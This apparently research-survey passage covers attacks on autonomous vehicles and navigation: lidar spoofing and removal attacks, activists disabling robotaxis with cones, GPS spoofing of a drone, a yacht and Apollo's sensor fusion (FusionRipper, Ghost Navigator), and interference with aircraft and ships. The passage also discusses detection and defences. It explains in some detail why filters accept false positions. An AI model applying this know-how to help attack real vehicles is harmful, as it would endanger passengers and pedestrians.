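| XT32, fingerprinting | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Against the XT32, the attack had a model-level success rate of up to 32% but never caused a collision. The likely reason is that the tracking software kept the parked car in memory between detections, as it did with stop signs in the simulations described earlier.

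The researchers could not test Waymo's lidars, which are not on the market. One newer lidar on their list looked almost immune mainly because they had no laser of the matching wavelength.

### Attacks on a moving car

Earlier physical tests had involved vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h and attackers at most 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in February 2025, describes a test well beyond those limits. On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. A roadside device automatically aimed at the lidar and began the attack when the car was about 110 metres away.

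At 60 km/h, the removal attack hid the pedestrian 100% of the time when the car was between 70 and 30 metres away, and 96% of the time between 30 and 20 metres. The car covers those 50 metres in three seconds. It needs about 20 metres to brake from that speed, not counting reaction time, so a driving system that relied on this detector would probably have reacted too late. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds.

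That lidar had no fingerprinting. For lidars that have it, the researchers designed a modified attack that uses partial knowledge of the scan timing. In a stationary test, this attack hid a car 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The lidar tested was the XT32, which had prevented every simulated collision in the earlier study.

The modified attack was less convincing on the road, where the researchers used a different fingerprinting lidar. At 60 km/h, it succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range, so the attack had no measurable effect there if success just means that the detector missed the pedestrian.

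The team also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under a removal attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

These attacks succeeded against the whole system, but at low speed and with a first-generation lidar. The software found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points, without a learned detector, so the attacks did not depend on any weakness in a machine-learning model.

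Neither study attacked a commercial robotaxi. A person drove in the high-speed tests, and software drove in the low-speed tests. Sato and colleagues concluded from the two together that an attack could very likely cause a crash at high speed. They saw no major technical obstacle to an attack on public roads, although their system was expensive and they assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. They acknowledged that Waymo may have its own countermeasures, and they warned companies before publishing.

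Whether a robotaxi would crash also depends on its other sensors. According to the review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a removal attack can cause a collision only if it works almost continuously and at close range, and if lidar dominates the vehicle's sensor fusion. A robotaxi that gives enough weight to its cameras or radar might still stop for a pedestrian missing from the point cloud.

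*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which false lidar points mislead software that estimates a vehicle's position by matching successive scans. The attack works in cities and indoors, where earlier versions often failed because the surroundings have many distinctive features. The paper also presents a defence that detects the attack by comparing the lidar's position estimate with one from onboard motion sensors.

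*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that existing countermeasures to removal attacks do not prevent serious failures such as missed pedestrians. It proposes a defence that uses the full waveform of the returning light, because an attacked point cloud is close to random noise.

### Cones on bonnets

In 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars in San Francisco, began disabling robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of such incidents over a few months. It describes one, in which the car's side lights flashed orange and the car stopped moving. The activists expected a coned car to stay there until someone removed the cone. Waymo had about 100 cars on the city's streets at a time, and Cruise had 100 by day and 300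 by night.

The group organised a "Week of Cone" before a state hearing on 13 July about letting Waymo and Cruise expand. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the group told viewers to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and place the cone gently on the bonnet. A reporter for Mission Local watched the activists stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. In the activists' experience, company staff could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes. Despite the protest, the regulator later voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

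A cone on a bonnet is probably not an adversarial example. The car may well detect the cone correctly and stop because its planning software, which decides when to drive and when to wait, is cautious. Neither company explained to reporters why cones disabled its cars.

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) had studied this kind of weakness the year before in *Too Afraid to Drive*. They searched three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware for situations where harmless objects made a car give up a normal manoeuvre. They found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently. In simulation, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road were enough.

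One of the flaws came from a cautious safety margin. Apollo's software added 0.4 metres to each obstacle beside the car's path and treated the lane as blocked if the remaining gap was narrower than the car. For a car 2.11 metres wide, objects on both sides would block the lane if they were less than 2.11 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.91 metres apart. A driver could pass through a slightly narrower gap, but the software would wait for as long as the objects stayed there.

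This study came closer than the lidar research to predicting what happened in San Francisco. Wan and colleagues expected attackers to use ordinary objects and listed politics among the possible motives. But they did not count stopping for an obstacle placed directly in front of the car as a vulnerability, because a car should stop for one, and the activists' method was hardly more sophisticated than placing such an obstacle.

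### Blocking and vandalism

Some people have attacked robotaxis more aggressively. In Denver, police believe one man threw eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times after the service began there in September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the man also blocked cars with a Toyota and traffic cones. Waymo said it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. Police had photographs and video of the man, but in November the district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage.

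A bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood on 11 July, and police later arrested a man (MyNewsLA, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026). Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026), published the same month, describes vandalism in San Francisco that left a passenger helpless and in danger. Stumpf adds that people have set Waymos on fire, smashed them and crashed into one during an illegal street gathering.

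None of these attacks required the car's software to misread anything. Blocking a car works because the software correctly detects the obstacle and stops. Eggs might cover a sensor, but the reports mention only cleaning costs and lost service. Nobody has published a complete count of such incidents, and news outlets probably favour those with good video.

### Failures that nobody intended

Robotaxis also get stuck and block the way when no one interferes with them. KQED reported that San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 cases in six months of 2023 in which driverless cars hindered rescue work. The cars drove through emergency tape, ran over fire hoses or blocked fire station driveways. The activists coned cars dozens of times in the same period, which is roughly the same order as the number of failures recorded by the emergency services alone.

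In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because of serious driving errors, not attacks. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that several of the robotaxis had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

A Waymo can also catch fire without arson. On the Fourth of July, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. A count of attacks based on photographs of stationary or burning cars would have included some of these failures.

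### What mileage and crash reports can show

Miles driven roughly indicate how many opportunities attackers have had. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. By December the fleet was adding about four million miles a week.

Over that distance, Waymo cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made the comparison itself, using methods published in peer-reviewed journals. The human figure excludes freeways and includes a correction for unreported crashes. The comparison is good evidence about ordinary driving but not much help in predicting how a Waymo would respond to a laser attack, because there is no record of how many of those miles, if any, involved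 one.

The crash counts come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, for any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. Waymo then groups the crashes by type, such as front-to-rear or pedestrian. These types describe who collided with whom and how, but not the cause, so a crash due to sensor spoofing or an adversarial object would look like any other crash of its type.

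Different attacks would probably cause different types of crash. If a false object made a robotaxi brake suddenly and the car behind hit it, the crash would be reported as front-to-rear, and the driver behind might get the blame. Such crashes account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, so a few caused by attacks would be hard to notice. An attack that hid a pedestrian from the robotaxi would be easier to look for, because Waymo's analysis lists only seven injury crashes involving pedestrians. An attack on the robotaxi's estimate of its position might cause a single-vehicle crash, and the analysis lists two of those with injuries.

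Crash data can miss a successful attack that blocks a street. If a false object or a cone on the bonnet made a car stop without a collision, there would be no crash to report. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, although the regulator may receive a report if the Waymo allegedly contributed. If a Waymo swerved to avoid a false object and made two other cars collide, the crash could therefore appear in the regulator's data but not in Waymo's injury rate.

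Investigators would need the lidar recording to identify a laser attack. Sato and colleagues note that their removal attack leaves randomly scattered points, a pattern that rarely occurs otherwise. A well-made false object would be harder to recognise from the point cloud alone, but investigators could check whether the cameras had recorded anything in the same place. Witnesses would be unlikely to help, because people cannot see the infrared laser light.

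## Steering drones and vehicles off course with false satellite signals: the research demonstrations

False satellite signals corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, whereas altered signs and laser pulses usually corrupt its estimate of what surrounds it. A vehicle that steers by a map can leave the road because its position estimate is wrong, even if it detects every object around it.

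### Why receivers accept imitation signals

A GNSS satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and converts that time into a distance. An error of one microsecond changes the distance by about 300 metres. With signals from at least four satellites, the receiver can calculate its three-dimensional position and the error of its own clock. If an attacker sends imitation signals with the right timing, the same calculation gives a false position.

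GPS satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are very weak on arrival and a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, explain that the format of civil signals is public and most of their content is predictable. When they wrote, civil signals also had no encryption or authentication, so a receiver could not check who had sent them. Military signals are much harder to imitate because outsiders cannot predict their codes.

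In a gradual takeover, the false signals at first agree with the real ones, so the reported position does not change when the receiver starts following them. The attacker then slowly moves the false position away from the true one. A cruder attack overpowers the real signals with false ones that do not match them. The receiver may briefly lose its position and then report one far away. Software or a crew can notice such a jump, but that does not restore the true position.

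The gradual method is much harder. In 2012, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys estimated in *Drone Hack* that more than 100 university researchers worldwide knew enough to build the necessary equipment from scratch within a year. They thought a commercial signal simulator could disrupt a drone's navigation but not take over the drone seamlessly.

### A hovering drone at White Sands

Shepard and his co-authors worked at the University of Texas at Austin, where Todd Humphreys directed a radionavigation laboratory. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the team tried to take over a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter about 1.5 metres long and similar to those that police forces used. It hovered automatically about 18 metres above a sandy basin, while the team transmitted from a hilltop 620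 metres away. (The university's announcement, *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), rounds this up to about a kilometre.)

The false signals immediately captured the drone's receiver and then indicated that the drone was drifting, so the autopilot tried to correct by flying in the opposite direction. In the last three demonstrations, the signals indicated that the drone was rising, and it dropped sharply. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from going out of control.

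False GPS signals made the Hornet Mini descend even though it measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height given by GPS. Its software still used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and the false speed distorted that prediction enough to cause the drop. A second sensor therefore gives limited protection if false GPS data can still affect the estimate through another measurement.

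Shepard and colleagues claimed only short-term control. Once false signals replace the real ones, the autopilot can no longer hold the drone in place, so the attacker has to steer it, which requires constantly knowing its true position to within metres. Making a drone crash is much easier than guiding it somewhere. In the test, the team owned the drone, knew where it was and had told it to stay there. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the result as a takeover of an unprotected drone in ideal conditions.

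At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that July, Humphreys said an attacker could hijack a drone "from miles away", FlightGlobal reported. That was further than the team had tried, although the university said they planned to test a moving drone from 10 kilometres the next year. In a statement to the same hearing, Michael Toscano, president of the drone industry's trade association, accepted that spoofing could work on a low, hovering drone with few safeguards. He argued that it was much harder in real conditions because an attacker must locate and track the target. Toscano had an interest in reassuring Congress, but the researchers' own account supports him on this point.

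*Taking It to the House* (2012), an excerpt from Humphreys's testimony, recommended that non-recreational civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms) have spoof-resistant navigation. Shepard and colleagues proposed defining spoof resistance with four standard attacks that a laboratory could reproduce. A system would pass if each attack either had no effect or triggered a warning. Like a robustness benchmark for image classifiers, such a test would cover only the attacks its designers included.

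### A yacht that drifted without appearing to

In June 2013 the group tested false GPS signals on a moving vessel, the 65-metre yacht White Rose of Drachs, as it sailed from Monaco to Rhodes. The experiment took place about 30 miles off the Italian coast, according to the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers had been invited aboard and transmitted from the upper deck towards the ship's two GPS antennas, so they did not have to follow the ship. A separate antenna gave them its true position.

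The researchers designed the false drift to look like the effect of an ocean current. At first the reported position moved sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The captain steered to correct the apparent drift, which took the yacht off its real course in the opposite direction. When the error reached 200 metres, the researchers increased the false drift to 2 metres per second, and at 700 metres they stopped increasing the error. The yacht then sailed parallel to its intended course while its instruments showed it on course.

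Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a detector they had designed, which compared the GPS position with the one expected from the ship's compass and speed. The speed sensor was broken, so they assumed a constant 15 knots. The detector missed the slow stage. During the fast stage, it raised the alarm before the error reached 700 metres in four of the five versions they tried, which differed only in when the checks began.

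The slow stage was hard to detect partly because it was short. At 0.5 metres per second, the error reaches 200 metres in 400 seconds. The detector checked every 250 seconds, so it had only one or two chances to catch the drift. More frequent checks would not necessarily help, because the false drift is harder to distinguish from ordinary noise over a shorter interval.

The risk from false satellite signals depends on how far a ship can safely stray from its course. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that with a 200-metre limit, as might apply near a harbour, a worst-case attack had about a 90% chance of pushing the ship past the limit undetected. With a seven-kilometre limit and slower drifts, the chance was close to zero.

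The captain was cooperating with the researchers, so the test could not show whether an unsuspecting crew would have noticed. Bhatti and Humphreys describe a more informative accident. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable on the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose, and the system began estimating the ship's position from compass and speed alone. The crew did not notice, even though the error grew to 31 kilometres and a buoy they expected was missing. The ship ran aground near Nantucket. Manufacturers later made the loss of GPS signals more obvious on ships' displays, but during a spoofing attack the signals do not appear to be lost.

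### The drone that Iran captured

The Texas experiments took place soon after an incident that may have involved spoofing. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a US surveillance drone that the CIA had been operating. According to Shepard and colleagues, an Iranian engineer said Iran had jammed the drone's control link, which made it fly home automatically using GPS, and had then sent false signals so that it landed in Iran instead of Afghanistan. US officials rejected this account and attributed the loss to a malfunction.

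Shepard and colleagues considered the Iranian claim "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They mention a conjecture that Iran could still have succeeded by jamming the military signals and imitating the civil ones, if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on those. It is not publicly known whether they had. The drone's undercarriage was damaged, probably in a rough landing, but that does not show why it landed where it did.

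Both governments had an interest in how the capture was explained, and nobody has published the flight data that might settle the question. The White Sands test adds little support for the Iranian account, because briefly steering a hovering civil helicopter is far easier than bringing down a military aircraft intact. The capture is documented, but its cause is too uncertain for it to count as a field example of spoofing.

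### How sensor fusion weighs a false position

The Hornet Mini had no independent way to measure its horizontal position, whereas a self-driving car usually does. Its lidar can match the surroundings to a detailed map and give a position accurate to centimetres. Most designs combine this with GNSS and motion sensors in a Kalman filter, an algorithm that repeatedly predicts the vehicle's position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is:

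new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error), and R is the variance of the measurement. The weight K is close to 0 when the prediction is much more certain than the measurement, and close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain.

Many filters also reject implausible measurements. A common test computes:

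(measurement − prediction)² / (P + R)

If the result exceeds 3.84, which should happen to about one genuine measurement in twenty, the filter discards the measurement or reduces its effect.

Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane and the filter's prediction is correct, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. GNSS has a typical error of 0.2 metres, so K = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. A false reading one metre to the right scores 1 / 0.05 = 20 on the test, and the filter discards it. A false reading of 0.4 metres scores 3.2 and passes, but it moves the estimate by only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 metres. Five accurate lidar readings, each with a typical error of 0.05 metres, then reduce that error to about half a centimetre.

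Now suppose that the lidar has matched the map poorly for a while, and the typical error of the prediction has grown to one metre. K rises to 1 / 1.04, or about 0.96. The false one-metre reading now scores only 0.96, so the filter accepts it and moves the estimate by 0.96 metres. Because the false reading appears precise, the filter also lowers its estimate of its own error. If the lidar then correctly places the car in the centre of the lane, with a typical error of 0.3 metres, its reading scores about 7.2, and the filter discards it as an outlier.

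From then on, the attacker can move the false position further with little correction from the lidar. None of this depends on a machine-learning model misreading an input, so robust accuracy would not measure the weakness.

### FusionRipper: waiting for the filter to become uncertain

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, looked for this weakness in the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo, which Baidu used in its robotaxi service in China. The software's reported average error was only 5.4 centimetres. On a local road, an off-road attack had to shift the car's estimated position sideways by about 0.9 metres, and a wrong-way attack, which would put the car in the oncoming lane, had to shift it by about 2.4 metres.

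Shen and colleagues first searched for the most damaging sequence of ten false readings, one per second, at each point in a four-minute recording from a drive in California. In 76% of cases, fusion kept even the most damaging sequence from moving the car's estimated position far enough for an off-road attack. On artificial data without sensor noise, the estimate never moved by more than 7.6 centimetres. In 14% of the real cases, the error grew exponentially and exceeded two metres. They call this the take-over effect and found that it occurred mainly when the filter or the lidar position was unusually uncertain.

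An attacker outside the car cannot see this uncertainty directly. The FusionRipper attack therefore starts with a small constant error and waits for the car to drift noticeably from the centre of its lane, a sign that the filter is giving GNSS too much weight. It then increases the error rapidly.

The researchers tested FusionRipper on six recordings of real drives, replacing the GNSS readings with false ones. The success rate is the share of possible starting times from which an attack of up to two minutes shifted the estimated position far enough.

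| Test on recorded drives | Off-road success | Wrong-way success |
|---|---|---|
| Random false positions, Apollo recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| FusionRipper, lowest result on six recordings | 97% | 91.3% |
| FusionRipper, average on six recordings | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| FusionRipper, settings chosen on other recordings | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| FusionRipper, Apollo recording, attacker's errors tripled | 84.3% | 74.2% |

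The two highest rows somewhat overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers tried all the attack settings on each recording and then chose the best. An attacker would have to choose settings before meeting the victim, so the fourth row is a better estimate, although its recordings all came from one research vehicle.

These figures describe only the position estimate. To include the car's response, the researchers calculated how Apollo would steer and adjusted the other sensor data to match. Success rates on the Apollo recording remained high, at 97.0% for off-road attacks and 93.9% for wrong-way attacks. The researchers did not test a real car, but they ran the complete driving system in two simulated scenarios, and the car hit a road barrier in one and a stop sign in the other.

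Apollo's object detection could not prevent these errors, because the system relied entirely on its estimated position to tell whether the car was in its lane. Shen and colleagues suggested using a camera to check the lane markings, as many ordinary cars already do. This might reveal the attack, but the car would still not know its exact position and might have to stop in a traffic lane. Digital signatures on satellite signals would also help, but an attacker could still record and replay genuine signals.

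Before publication, the team informed 29 companies that were developing or testing self-driving vehicles. In an article also titled *Drift with Devil*, Shen reported that 17 had begun to investigate and one had started work on a fix. He advised companies to keep safety drivers in their cars. The companies' responses don't show how many had the weakness. Shen did not name the companies or say what their investigations found, and Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software the team could obtain.

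### Ghost Navigator: how the car's motion changes the odds

FusionRipper's designers had found no significant link between the readings of a car's motion sensors and the take-over effect. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did find one in *The Ghost Navigator*, using noise-free data they generated for cars that were cruising, accelerating or turning. In a Kalman filter modelled on Apollo's, stronger acceleration increased the weight given to GNSS. At higher speeds and accelerations, the same false GNSS readings pushed the position estimate further sideways, by up to 31% more than expected. The rate of turning alone made little difference.

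The effect of speed on K was less regular. In turning cars, K first fell and then rose as speed increased. Apollo's software made larger sideways errors at higher speeds, as predicted, in the range the researchers tested, 0.5 to 4.5 metres per second.

Zhang and colleagues then designed attacks that start when the car accelerates or cruises fast, without first waiting for it to drift. They tested these and FusionRipper on a Baidu recording, adding large errors to both. Their method succeeded in 82% of off-road attempts and 73.5% of wrong-way attempts, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper. It was also more predictable, since none of its successful attacks took longer than 32 seconds, while some of FusionRipper's took almost 80.

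The size of the improvement is uncertain. FusionRipper's designers had reported success rates of 84.3% and 74.2% with tripled errors on what appears to be the same recording, and these are about as good as the new method's results. The later team's error model included a delay for the attacker's reaction, and other details may also have differed. The comparison is better evidence that motion matters than that the new attack is much stronger.

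Unlike the FusionRipper team, Zhang and colleagues tested a real vehicle, a small self-driving one running Apollo. It struck the kerb both when driving straight and when turning. But it travelled at only 1 to 4 metres per second, and the researchers inserted the false positions in its software because the law did not allow them to broadcast false signals. The test therefore confirms that a wrong position can steer the vehicle into a kerb, but it did not measure how hard it is to capture a moving receiver. On the project's web page, also titled *The Ghost Navigator*, the researchers acknowledge that spoofing at high speed has practical problems.

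### What these attacks require

Each of these demonstrations targeted a specific vehicle. The Texas team took over its own drone and a yacht whose crew was cooperating, and the attacks on cars target one vehicle whose behaviour the attacker has studied. Shen and colleagues suggest that a company might carry out such an attack to damage a rival's reputation, and do not rule out terrorism or murder. Few other motives would justify so much effort against a single car.

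The attacker must also know the victim's position precisely. The FusionRipper researchers assumed a typical error of about six centimetres, which they thought an attacker could achieve by following the victim in another self-driving car. Any error in locating the victim shifts the false position by the same amount, and the filter may then reject it or the car may drift the wrong way.

The false signals must keep reaching the victim as it moves. The yacht carried the transmitter on board, and FusionRipper assumes the attacker follows closely in another car. Zhang and colleagues say their method does not need a following car, but their wrong-way attacks took 22 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h travels about 300 metres in that time, so a roadside transmitter would have to cover that distance while the attacker tracked the car's speed and direction.

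Finally, the attack must remain unnoticed until the vehicle is far enough off course, so the false drift begins slowly and the signals must look as precise as real ones. Stealth matters much less to an attacker who only wants to deprive vehicles of a reliable position. Interference with aircraft and ships often affects many receivers at once, and wartime spoofing of attack drones can succeed just by making them miss, so neither requires tracking a particular victim to the centimetre.

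## Satellite-navigation interference with aircraft and ships

Airliners and merchant ships have crews, but they provide the best public record of GNSS interference because they continually broadcast the positions their receivers compute. Armed forces publish no comparable data about their drones. Aircraft broadcast their positions about twice a second through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), and ships do so less often through AIS (the Automatic Identification System). The messages are unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable radio can collect them. If a false signal misleads a receiver, the aircraft or ship broadcasts the wrong position.

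Most of these aircraft and ships are bystanders. According to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, an association of air traffic control organisations, interference disrupts civil flights over or near conflict zones even though nobody is targeting them directly. The broadcasts can therefore show how common interference is, where it occurs and what false positions it creates. They are less useful for predicting the harm it would do to an autonomous vehicle, because a crew can often notice the problem and compensate.

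### How broadcasts reveal interference

Each aircraft broadcasts a rating of how far its position can be trusted, and jamming lowers that rating. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses these ratings to monitor interference. A rating of 11 means that the position is accurate to within 7.5 metres, and 0 means that it could be wrong by more than 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres). EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad, and calculates the daily share of aircraft in a region with a bad rating. To help exclude faulty receivers, it counts only aircraft that had a good signal earlier in the flight and looks for several affected aircraft in the same area.

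Spoofing leaves other traces. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues) uses a Stanford University detector that flags jumps in position greater than an aircraft could have flown. Other signs are several aircraft reporting the same place at once, an airliner apparently cruising at landing speed, and a sudden change in the difference between GPS altitude and the altitude measured by air pressure. A Mongolian airliner showed this last sign in December 2023, when its reported position jumped to Smolensk, Russia.

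The method can miss interference. ADS-B positions depend on a single civil GPS signal, public networks have few ground stations in Russia, and there are no data from areas where airliners have stopped flying. The Stanford team saw almost daily spoofing near the India-Pakistan border from mid-2024, then a gap in late April and early May 2025. Fighting had broken out between the two countries, and the researchers think the spoofing probably continued while airliners stayed away.

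EASA's ranking for the week to 25 November 2026 lists 43 affected regions of airspace. Ankara came first, followed by the Emirates, Yangon, Lahore and Jeddah. Warsaw, Helsinki and Tallinn were also on the list, so interference also occurs well away from the front lines of any war.

### Recorded losses, reports and estimates

Published statistics on interference count different things. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects both automatic recordings and reports from airlines. The recordings in IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) include about 1.5 million GPS losses in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. A flight can lose GPS more than once, so these rates don't give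 the share of flights affected.

*GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) gives IATA's figures for January 2023 to September 2024. Airlines reported 36,253 cases of interference, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, of which 25,756 were jamming and 10,497 spoofing. Over the same period, the automatic system recorded 998,073 losses of GPS, or 79.85 per 1,000 flights, about 100 times the reported rate. The recorded rate is also higher than those for 2023 and 2024 in IATA's later assessment, probably because the set of flights or the counting method changed. Changes over time within one IATA document are more reliable than the rates themselves.

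In the most widely quoted figures, reported jamming was 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reported spoofing was 193% higher (IATA, 2026). *3 Emerging Technologies to Outsmart Aircraft GPS Spoofing/Jamming*, from the American business aviation association NBAA, gives the same percentages as the rise from 2024 to 2025. IATA's release is the better authority, and its two-year period implies slower growth, equivalent to a steady increase of about 29% a year for jamming and 71% for spoofing.

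Reporting rules affect these numbers. In its guidance, EASA allows airlines not to tell their national authority about jamming that had no effect on safety, because such reports add little to what ADS-B data already show, but it still asks them to report every case of spoofing. If airlines apply the same policy to what they send IATA, spoofing will appear to grow faster than jamming even if both grow at the same rate.

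No one has an exact count of spoofed flights. CANSO cites a working group organised by OPSGROUP, a network of pilots and other flight staff, which found that jamming and spoofing incidents rose from about 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day in August. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports the group's estimate that spoofing alone affected 41,000 flights between mid-July and mid-August 2024. *GNSS interference a growing threat in the U.S*, from the pilot training company FlightSafety, cites a US Federal Aviation Administration figure of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025. The last two figures do not show a decline in spoofing, because one is an estimate of flights and the other is a number of reports.

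A Honeywell executive told Aviation Week, in *Spoofing*, that EASA had reported 6,000 spoofing events in Europe in 2024, a quarter of them during approach to an airport. He said the true number was believed to be 50 times higher. Honeywell sells navigation equipment, but IATA's data also suggest that reports capture only a small part of the problem.

EconoTimes credits the 36,253 reports to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The figures match those that IATA presented at an ICAO meeting. According to UT Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), six European countries separately told ICAO that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights. This figure counts flights rather than reports, and many of the crews may never have filed a report.

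National figures suggest uneven growth. Sweden recorded 55 incidents in all of 2023 and 733 in roughly the first eight months of 2025, as FTN News' *German Flights Disrupted by GPS Spoofing Surge in 2025* (2025) reports. Latvia recorded 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier, according to BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). The rate of recorded losses was also almost the same in 2024 and 2025, so jamming may have levelled off in some places, though far above its level of a few years ago.

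### False tracks at the speed of drones

A spoofed airliner often appears to be flying in circles over a place far from its actual position. Lo and colleagues measured the size and speed of these false tracks in several regions in March 2025.

| Region | Width of false track | Apparent speed | Likely target, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2 to 11 km | About 200 km/h at Smolensk | Cruise missiles or fixed-wing drones |
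| India–Pakistan border | About 300 to 380 m | About 110 km/h | Perhaps small military drones |
| Myanmar | 60 to 400 m | About 70 km/h on the largest circle | Perhaps small commercial drones |

None of these tracks would make sense for an airliner, which cruises at about 900 km/h, or 250 metres per second. An aircraft flying in a circle accelerates sideways at v²/r, where v is its speed and r is the circle's radius. An airliner cruising around a circle 400 metres across would accelerate at 250²/200, or about 310 metres per second squared, more than 30 times the acceleration of gravity. A small drone could easily fly the same circle at 70 km/h.

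The Shahed-136 attack drone cruises at about 185 km/h, close to the speed at Smolensk. Russia and Iran use the drone, and Ukraine has imitated it in its own long-range designs.

 

The researchers use the Shahed only as an example of the type of drone, since the targets over Russia would presumably be Ukrainian. The match is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the Smolensk speed as 200 knots (about 370 km/h), twice the speed of a Shahed. Both speeds are far too slow for a cruising airliner.

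The targets are inferred from size and speed, because nobody running these transmitters has confirmed them. The inference is reasonable, since navigation software may reject a position that moves in ways the vehicle can't, which gives someone spoofing drones a reason to imitate a drone's speed. The researchers add that forces fighting the military government in Myanmar tend to use small commercial drones. The spoofing there continued after the March 2025 earthquake, when international rescue teams needed GNSS.

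Russian tracks also vary more in shape. Besides circles, the Stanford team found semicircles, straight lines and an eleven-sided polygon.

### Jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad

Lo and colleagues looked most closely at Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, because many airliners pass nearby and Poland has plenty of ground stations. Occasional jamming began there around 2022 and grew stronger until it affected aircraft up to about 250 kilometres away. Regular spoofing began around 9 November 2024.

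Some aircraft experienced both kinds of interference in turn. On 9 March 2025, a small passenger jet lost its position, then reported that it was in Kaliningrad, then lost that position too before recovering its true one. The same day, an Airbus A350 appeared to fly three-quarters of a circle and then head north in a straight line. The researchers suggest this track may imitate an aircraft lining up to land.

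In May 2025, a monitoring receiver in the Polish port of Gdynia, about 90 kilometres away, picked up interference on two frequency bands. The interference affected the American, European, Chinese and Russian satellite systems, so switching between them would have helped little. The monitor detected no spoofing, which may mean that the jamming and the spoofing came from separate transmitters.

Ships in the same waters were harder to study because they broadcast their positions irregularly, and a missing position may mean only that nobody received the message. One ship reported many positions in nearly the same place, and then its reported position jumped to port, probably because its equipment had been estimating its position without GPS.

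Researchers disagree about whether the interference near Kaliningrad is aimed at civil traffic or only affects it incidentally. Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas takeover experiments, thinks interference from so far behind the front is more likely to be offensive. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, describes jamming and spoofing in general as a simple way to protect against drones. The false tracks alone cannot settle the question, because a transmitter meant to stop drones and one meant to harass airliners could produce similar data.

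### How field spoofing differs from a stealthy takeover

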